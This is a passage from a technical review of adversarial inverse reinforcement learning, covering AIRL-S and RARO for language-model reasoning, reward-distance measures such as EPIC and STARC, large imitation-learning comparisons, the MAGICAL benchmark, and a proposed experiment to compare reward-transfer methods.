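| Hopper | 2028 ± 82 | 2056 ± 92 | 2143 ± 80 | 2106 ± 76 |
| Walker | 2108 ± 293 | 1982 ± 101 | 2072 ± 576 | 2229 ± 600 |
| Ant | 4308 ± 306 | 5521 ± 674 | 5707 ± 210 | 6085 ± 804 |
| Humanoid | 6512 ± 291 | 6521 ± 337 | 5809 ± 106 | 5921 ± 301 |

With enough demonstrations, the adversarial methods do about as well as GRACE on the hopper and walker and better on the humanoid. The researchers suspect that the language model can't reason well about the long lists of numbers that describe the humanoid's body. So GRACE's advantage seems to depend on states that are easy to describe in words or symbols. The table doesn't include tests with a damaged leg or any other change in the dynamics, so it doesn't measure the kind of transfer that Fu and colleagues designed AIRL for.

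### Reasoning steps as actions

*AIRL-S* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies AIRL to a language model that solves problems step by step. The state is the question and the steps so far, the action is the next step, and the policy is the language model. The discriminator has AIRL's usual form, where π is the probability that the policy gives to the next step.

The model attempts each question several times, and the algorithm stores the attempts that end in the correct answer as demonstrations, so no human expert is needed. These demonstrations don't label individual steps, which means the discriminator must learn which steps distinguish correct solutions from the policy's usual attempts.

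We can calculate what it should learn if all the stored solutions come from the current policy. The ideal discriminator compares how often a step occurs in correct solutions with how often it occurs overall, given the same earlier steps. By Bayes' rule, the resulting reward is

log(chance of success after the step / chance of success before it).

If a step raises the model's chance of success from 40% to 60%, its reward is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. A step that lowers the chance from 40% to 20% gets −0.69. The reward therefore works like a shaping term, with Φ as the logarithm of the chance of success. It contains no new information about what counts as a good answer, but it can speed up learning by showing where a solution went right or wrong.

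The policy trains on a weighted sum of this objective and the GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) objective. GRPO is a common method that compares several attempts at the same question by whether their final answers are correct. The answer check therefore affects training through both GRPO and the choice of demonstrations.

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 160,000 questions, most of them from a mathematics collection. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

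| Benchmark | Before | After AIRL-S |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| AMC (mathematics) | 33.7 | 59.0 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 72.0 | 80.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 32.5 | 40.2 |
| HumanEval (code) | 81.7 | 85.1 |
| LeetCode (code) | 47.4 | 54.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 28.0 | 31.3 |
| MBPP (code) | 79.4 | 83.3 |
| Average | 48.9 | 57.5 |

The average is close to the 57.0 of GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024. More than a third of the improvement comes from the AMC problems. Most of the training questions were mathematical too, so any reinforcement learning on them might have produced a similar pattern. The baselines are other published models, which had different training data. Isolating AIRL's contribution would require a comparison with the same model trained on the same questions with GRPO alone. In a separate analysis, Jin and colleagues report that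 a balanced mixture of the two objectives improves both training and the search described below.

Qwen's pretraining data may include some of these public problems. That would raise the score both before and after reinforcement learning, so it can't easily explain the whole gain. But reinforcement learning might also make a model better at retrieving answers it has memorised.

### Reusing the step reward

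After training, AIRL-S reuses the learned reward to choose among several solutions to a new problem. Each solution gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. The system adds up the scores of solutions that reach the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total. If two solutions that end in 12 score 0.4 and 0.3, and one that ends in 15 scores 0.6, the system answers 12. It can also use the reward at each step of the search to discard weak continuations before a solution is complete.

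Jin and colleagues report that their reward selects better solutions than reward models trained on labelled steps do, including when other language models write the solutions. The reward is thus reused on new problems and with new policies. As in Masked IRL's test on the physical robot, it ranks existing candidates and is not used to train a new policy.

The calculation above suggests a limit to this reuse. The reward measures how much a step helps the model that AIRL-S trained, and the same step may not help another model. For example, a substitution raises the chance of success only if the model can finish the algebra. The published formulas also use f − log π as the search score rather than f alone, although only f stays informative once the policy matches the demonstrations.

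### Competing with an expert's answer

AIRL-S needs questions whose answers a program can check. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) removes this requirement with RARO (relativistic adversarial reasoning optimisation). The demonstrations are questions with expert answers but no reasoning, such as a prompt and a poem. The policy is a language model that reasons before it answers. A critic, which uses the same language model, replaces the discriminator.

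The derivation starts from maximum likelihood, as in the maximum-entropy method, but allows for what the language model already knows. If training keeps the policy close to a reference model π_ref, the optimal policy is

π(answer) proportional to π_ref(answer) · exp(r(answer)/β)

where β sets how strongly training holds the policy back. Suppose a good answer has a reward of 1, all others have 0, and β is 0.2. If the reference model produces the good answer 1% of the time, the optimal policy produces it about 60% of the time. If the reference model produces it only 0.01% of the time, the figure is about 1.5%. The reward can therefore bring out abilities that the pretrained model already has, but has much less effect on those it almost entirely lacks.

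Cai and colleagues first tried a critic that classifies a single answer as expert-written or not. The policy gets a reward of 1 if its answer is classified as expert-written and 0 otherwise. As the policy improved, the critic's accuracy fell to chance, so the rewards became random regardless of the answer and training became unstable.

RARO's critic instead compares an expert's answer with the policy's answer to the same question and either identifies one as the expert's or selects a tie. The critic receives a reward of 1 for a correct choice, the policy receives 1 if the critic picks its answer, and each receives a fixed reward between 0 and 1 for a tie. When the answers are equally good, a tie gives the policy a steady reward instead of a random one. Cai and colleagues report that allowing ties was crucial. They also train the critic on a mixture of old and new answers so that it doesn't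 forget earlier mistakes, much as the original AIRL kept samples from previous iterations.

RARO was tested on three tasks. In Countdown, the model combines four numbers to make 24, which is hard to do but easy to check. In DeepMath, checking an answer can be as hard as finding it. The third task is writing poems, which GPT-5 judges. The baselines, which also learn without an answer check, include training directly on the expert answers, training on those answers with explanations the model writes for them, and repeatedly training the model to prefer the expert's answer to its own.

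With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, RARO beat the best baseline on Countdown by 13.7 percentage points and came close to reinforcement learning with a true answer check. With a model of 7 billion parameters, it beat the best baseline by 8.2 points on DeepMath and by 19.1 points in poetry, measured by win rate against expert poems with GPT-5 as the judge. All the methods had the same data and training set-up, so differences in pretrained knowledge can't explain these gains. Among the methods that build on pretrained models, RARO therefore provides the clearest evidence that an adversarial reward itself improves performance.

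The poetry result is less certain than the other two because it relies on a single judge. The critic and the judge are both language models, so they may both score some features, such as a certain kind of imagery, higher than human readers would. Human ratings would test this.

RARO's critic is also less reusable than AIRL's reward. It learned to compare a policy's answer with an expert's, and a new question comes without an expert's answer. The critic could still compare two candidate answers, but training a second model on its output would require expert answers or another standard for comparison.

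## Comparing the methods under a common test

Comparing published scores can't show which extension is best, because even plain AIRL scores very differently across studies. Several groups have tested it on the disabled ant and on a maze with a changed wall, training a new policy on the learned reward each time. On the ant, Fu and colleagues got 130.3 and Yu and colleagues got −76.21.

The original demonstrations all showed the ant running forward, but Yu and colleagues trained a single AIRL model on both walking directions, and one reward can't favour both. Even with the ant's legs intact, the model's own policy scored only 127.61, compared with the expert's 968.80. The score of −76.21 with disabled legs is therefore mainly evidence about mixed goals and only weak evidence about new dynamics.

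Scores in the maze vary just as much. The study that introduced VAIRL reports −15.3 for AIRL and −9.14 for AIRL with a gradient penalty. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) reports −22.7 for a public implementation of AIRL on the original maze.

| Study | Set-up | New policy on AIRL's reward | Expert, or policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
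| Original AIRL | one target, state-only reward | −8.82 | −8.45 |
| EAIRL | one target, state-only reward | −8.07 | −4.98 |
| VAIRL | mirrored maze, no velocity in the input | −15.3 | −5.1 |
| VAIRL | the same, with a gradient penalty | −9.14 | −5.1 |
| Reward distances | one target, state-only reward, public code | −22.7 | −6.59 |
| PEMIRL | one reward for 100 different targets | −29.07 | −5.37 |

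These numbers could support almost any ranking if the differences in set-up were ignored. VAIRL (−10.0) and PEMIRL (−9.04) both beat AIRL in their own studies but score worse than AIRL did in the original AIRL study. On the ant, PEMIRL's 152.62 is better than the original study's 130.3 but worse than the 175.51 that Qureshi and colleagues got from state-only AIRL.

Some of the variation is only a matter of scale. Dividing each ant score by the score for the true reward gives 41% for both Fu and colleagues and Qureshi and colleagues. In the maze, where scores are negative, one can instead measure how much of the gap between the random and expert scores a method closes. But rescaling can't correct for a different task, and it can make a failed method look better than it is. In Yu and colleagues' original maze, random actions scored −51.39, AIRL −18.15 and the expert −5.21. AIRL therefore closes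 72% of the gap, even though it has no information about the target.

### Testing the reward without its first policy

To test a reward on its own, researchers have to discard the policy trained alongside it, and they usually train a new one from scratch on that reward in a changed environment. Gleave and colleagues point out that a good reward can fail this test and a bad one can pass it.

A good reward fails if the reinforcement-learning algorithm can't find the behaviour that earns it, as happened in the simulated houses used to test LC-RL. Training another policy on the true reward, with the same algorithm and training budget, shows how much of the failure is due to the algorithm.

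An incorrect learned reward can pass a test if its errors don't affect what the agent does during that test. Suppose a user prefers room A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent correctly goes to A while A is open, but if someone locks A, it goes to C, the user's last choice.

### The EPIC distance

When a simulation's true reward is known, researchers can also compare the learned reward with it directly. Doubling a reward or adding a shaping term changes its values but not the best policy, so subtracting one reward from the other can show a difference even when both have the same best policy. Gleave and colleagues' EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) ignores both kinds of change.

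It first converts each reward R to a standard form:

C(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γ · m(s′) − m(s) − γ · M

Here m(s) is the average reward for leaving state s with a random action and a random next state, and M is the average of m over all states. A shaping term changes R and the averages by amounts that cancel. The distance then depends on the correlation ρ between the two standard forms:

distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

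Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, uncorrelated rewards about 0.71, and exactly opposite rewards 1. The researcher chooses which transitions to include in the correlation, and this choice is called the coverage distribution.

In the example with three rooms, let the true reward be 2 in A, 1 in B and 0 in C, with γ = 0.9. Adding a shaping term with Φ = 10 in A and 0 elsewhere raises the reward for moving from B to A from 1 to 10. Under the true reward, the standard form of this move is 1 + 0.9 × 2 − 1 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Under the shaped reward, the average reward for leaving a room is −5 in A, 4 in B and 0.67 overall, so the standard form is 10 − 4.5 − 4 − 0.6, which is also 0.9. The standard forms match for every other move too, so the distance between the two rewards is 0.

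The mistaken reward gives 2 in A, 0 in B and 1 in C. If the agent arrives in each room equally often, the correlation between the mistaken and true rewards is 0.5 and the distance is also 0.5, even though the agent goes to A under both rewards. But if the chosen transitions never end in B, the distance is 0 despite the mistake.

For a state-only reward r, the standard form simplifies to γ times the difference between r(s′) and the average of r, so EPIC just measures how well the two rewards correlate over the states the agent arrives in. Rewards that also depend on the next state are harder to compare, because m requires scores for random pairs of states, including pairs where moving from one to the other is physically impossible. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that computing the standard form exactly requires every transition, which is feasible only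 in small environments, so larger ones require samples.

EPIC can also detect differences between rewards that matter only when the dynamics change. Gleave and colleagues built two rewards for a small grid that favour the same route when every move succeeds, but different routes when the agent can slip towards a cliff. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27. A rough version of EPIC compared 25 pairs of rewards in 17 seconds, while training policies for the same comparison would have taken about four hours.

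### What a small distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove that a policy which is optimal for the learned reward loses at most

16 · K · ‖R‖ · distance / (1 − γ)

in true reward, where ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward and K measures how well the coverage distribution matches the transitions that the optimal policies make. The bound is loose. If every reward is +1 or −1, total reward lies between −1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ), so even with perfect coverage (K = 1) the bound is informative only for distances below 1/8.

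*STARC* (2023), which proposes a different family of distances, makes a more basic objection by proving that a small EPIC distance doesn't guarantee a small loss as a share of the reward at stake. The environment with two groups of states, where every move switches group, shows how. Suppose both states in X are worth 100, y1 is worth 1 and y2 is worth 0. A learned reward that swaps the values of y1 and y2 has an EPIC distance of only about 0.007 if the agent arrives in each state equally often, because both rewards give 100 to the states in X. But the agent visits X every other step whatever it does. The only choice that affects its reward is between y1 and y2, and an agent that optimizes the learned reward chooses wrong every time.

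A large EPIC distance doesn't prove that a policy will fail, either. As Gleave and colleagues note, if actions have no effect in the test environment, all rewards lead to the same result. EPIC is therefore more useful for explaining the result of re-optimisation than as a substitute for it.

### AIRL's reward in the maze

Gleave and colleagues applied both tests to AIRL in the original maze, with 100,000 steps of demonstrations. They compared it with regression on the true reward's values and with preference learning from comparisons labelled using the true reward, both of which had more information than AIRL. The distances below use transitions from a mixture of random and expert behaviour, and the scores for new policies are means over nine training runs.

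| Reward | EPIC distance | Policy trained alongside it | New policy, same maze | New policy, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | below 0.001 | none | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.026 | none | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preference learning | 0.057 | none | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.404 | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.894 | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The policies trained alongside AIRL's rewards did about as well as one trained on the true reward. But new policies trained on those rewards failed even in the original maze, so the moved wall can't be the cause of the failure. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards are reasonable for the moves the first policy made but not for those of a policy that has just started training. Gleave and Habryka had reported the same problem in their metalearning work.

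This contradicts the original AIRL result, where a new policy scored −8.82 after the wall moved. Fu and colleagues used a linear reward function and kept old policy samples to prevent this failure. Gleave and colleagues used a neural network with two hidden layers and a different reinforcement-learning algorithm, and it is unclear from the results which difference mattered. They tuned preference learning but mostly used the default settings for AIRL, although they also selected the best of five AIRL runs. Because they aimed to test distances rather than rank learning methods, the table is weak evidence that AIRL is worse in general, but much stronger evidence that a good imitation score is a poor indicator of reward quality.

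EPIC clearly separated the rewards that worked from those that didn't, but it ranked the failures less well. Gleave and colleagues also built a reward called Mirage, which is correct everywhere except near a false target on the wrong side of the wall. Its distance of 0.397 is slightly smaller than state-only AIRL's, but its policy did worse after the wall moved (−29.1). When computed only on the expert's transitions, Mirage's distance was almost zero, because the expert never goes near the false target.

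The preference reward scored 1.55 points better than the true reward after the wall moved. The true reward defines the task, so the gap probably comes from policy training. The difference between VAIRL (−10.0) and AIRL with a gradient penalty (−9.14) in a similar maze is smaller, at 0.86 points.

### Half a million agents

The largest controlled comparison of adversarial methods tests imitation. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) implemented more than 50 design choices in one program and trained over 500,000 agents on ten tasks, including walking robots and a simulated hand. They drew settings at random and scored each agent by its average true reward during training. For each choice they report the 95th percentile, roughly what a user would get from the best of 13 random settings.

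The comparison covered seven ways of regularising the discriminator to keep it from overfitting or becoming too accurate. Spectral normalisation, which limits how steeply the output can change, did best overall. The gradient penalty did only slightly worse, as did two standard techniques from supervised learning: dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, and weight decay, which shrinks the weights. On the four easiest walking tasks, well-tuned agents did very well without regularisation.

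The information bottleneck wasn't among the seven, but the result suggests that dropout would be a useful control for it. Dropout is much simpler and also adds noise, and noise may explain much of VAIRL's improvement in the larger maze.

In 2020, Lionel Blondé and colleagues concluded from a single configuration that off-policy adversarial imitation needs a gradient penalty, but Orsini and colleagues got excellent results without one in the same environments. They found that an unregularised discriminator works much better with a very low learning rate, so a comparison that fixes the learning rate can make regularisation look more important than it is. In their experiments, input scaling often mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

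Orsini and colleagues found that two parts of AIRL's discriminator did not improve imitation. The shaping term made little difference, and including the policy's action probabilities hurt, mainly with the off-policy algorithm SAC. They acknowledge that AIRL includes these parts to recover a transferable reward, but they didn't test transfer. The best settings for imitation and transfer may conflict. Off-policy algorithms needed far less experience to imitate well, but Zhang and colleagues found that rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly.

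The best reward formula also depended on who gave the demonstrations. AIRL's performed best when they came from trained agents, and GAIL's when they came from people. This is possibly because AIRL's reward corresponds to a divergence that becomes infinite if the policy visits any state the expert never visits, whereas GAIL's has a finite limit. People pause and vary their timing, so a robot may be unable to match them exactly. This explanation is tentative because only two tasks had human data. Still, the maze and ant results all rest on demonstrations from trained agents, and the methods could rank differently with human demonstrators.

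Orsini and colleagues didn't test metalearning, context variables, semantic terms or instructions, and they evaluated every policy in the environment where it had trained.

### MAGICAL's controlled changes

Toyer, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation*, designed their tests around changes between training and use. A small robot with a gripper moves coloured blocks around a two-dimensional space. There are eight tasks, such as arranging the blocks in a line or pushing all blocks of the right colour into a marked region. People demonstrate each task from one fixed starting arrangement, and the tests then change one thing at a time:

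- small shifts in position
- a completely new layout
- the blocks' colours
- their shapes
- their number
- friction and motor strength

A final test combines all the changes that apply to the task. Every episode of a task has the same length, so an agent can't learn anything about the goal from when an episode ends.

These changes don't fit neatly into the categories of new dynamics and new goals. If the marked region changes from green to blue, the robot should collect blue blocks instead of green ones. The rule is the same, but the correct final arrangement is different. A reward for putting green blocks in the region would fail, while a reward for putting matching blocks there would succeed. The maze and ant tests can't show which of these two kinds of reward a method has learned. However, MAGICAL's test of dynamics is mild, because it changes friction and motor strength only slightly,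 whereas the disabled ant needs a new way of walking.

Toyer and colleagues tested behavioural cloning, GAIL and a version of GAIL with a gradient penalty. They also tried training on several tasks at once, randomly altering the images during training, and using different camera views. All the methods overfitted to the demonstrated arrangement, which was clearest when positions or colours changed a lot. The additional techniques sometimes helped with small changes, but not with changes that required substantially different behaviour.

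The tests therefore cover the gradient penalty and joint training, which are the simple alternatives to the bottleneck and metalearning respectively, but not AIRL or any of its extensions. The benchmark can evaluate learned rewards as well as policies, so researchers could add the missing methods without building a new environment.

### Recent work on reward transfer

Recent research on transfer has mostly kept the goal fixed. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the transfer of a reward from one setting to another, for example from a closed test track to city streets. The dynamics, discount factor and amount of randomness in the policy may all differ, but the true reward is the same. The paper argues for taking the new environment into account while learning from the old one. Villin and colleagues likewise assume a single expert reward. The ReWiND experiments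 did train policies for new goals on a frozen reward, but they did not include an adversarial baseline.

As of October 2026, no published benchmark appears to compare metalearning, information bottlenecks, semantic terms and instructions on the same tasks. The available replications cover plain AIRL, and their results conflict. Qureshi et al. and Zhang et al. got good transfer in the maze and on the ant, but Gleave et al. did not get good transfer in the maze.

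### An experiment that would separate the methods

A suitable environment would be a simulated house with movable walls, a robot that researchers can damage, and goals that people can describe in a sentence. Every method would learn from the same human demonstrations of perhaps 100 goals, each with several descriptions. The tests would cover all eight combinations of old or new dynamics, old or new goals, and familiar or new wording. The condition in which nothing changes is essential because it would reveal a reward that can't train a new policy even in its original environment, as happened to Gleave and colleagues.

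The test should change the dynamics by different amounts. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that, under certain conditions, demonstrations from one environment can be enough to recover a reward that transfers when the changes are small. Testing each method with a slippery floor, a moved wall and a damaged leg would show where it stops working.

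For each test goal, the researchers would provide one demonstration from the original house and one instruction. They should report results with the demonstration alone, the instruction alone and both. Otherwise, a method that uses instructions might score higher just because it had more information about the goal. New wording shouldn't affect a method that uses only the demonstration, so any change in its score would show how noisy the scores are.

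Each extension also needs a control that lacks only the addition in question.

| Addition | Control |
|---|---|
| Metalearned starting weights | the same network, pretrained on all tasks and then fine-tuned |
| Mutual-information term for the context variable | the same networks, with the discriminator training the inference network |
| Cap on information | the same encoders with dropout or a gradient penalty, and no cap |
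| Semantic terms | the same events as ordinary inputs to the reward network |
| Instruction | the same network, with the goal's position in place of the sentence |

The control for instructions would separate failures in understanding language from other failures. If the reward works when it receives the cup's position but not when it receives "fetch the cup", the problem is in understanding the sentence.

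All methods should have the same total number of simulated steps, but the result will depend on how many new tasks share the original training. PEMIRL's original training in the maze took 32 million steps, and each new policy took another 5.4 million. The original training adds 3.2 million steps per task if there are ten new tasks, but only 0.32 million if there are 100. The researchers should therefore report the steps for the original training separately from those for each new policy. Each version should also get the same tuning, for example 13 random settings, with the choice based on goals and changes that don't appear in the final tests.

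Five runs per method, the usual number in these studies, would be too few. In the larger VAIRL maze, the cap on information raised the average score by 11.7, but the standard deviations were over 30. With that much variation, a difference of this size would need about 76 runs of each version to reach twice its standard error. Learning 80 rewards with each of 11 methods (AIRL, five extensions and five controls) and training one new policy per reward in each of the eight conditions would require 7,040 policies. Orsini and colleagues trained about 70 times as many agents, although agents in a simulated house would probably take longer to train.

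Finally, the researchers should measure the EPIC distance between each learned reward and the true reward for the goal being tested, using transitions from the changed house. If a policy fails and the distance is close to zero, the reinforcement-learning algorithm is the most likely cause, and a policy trained on the true reward should fail as well. If the distance is large and the policy trained on the true reward succeeds, the learned reward is probably the cause.
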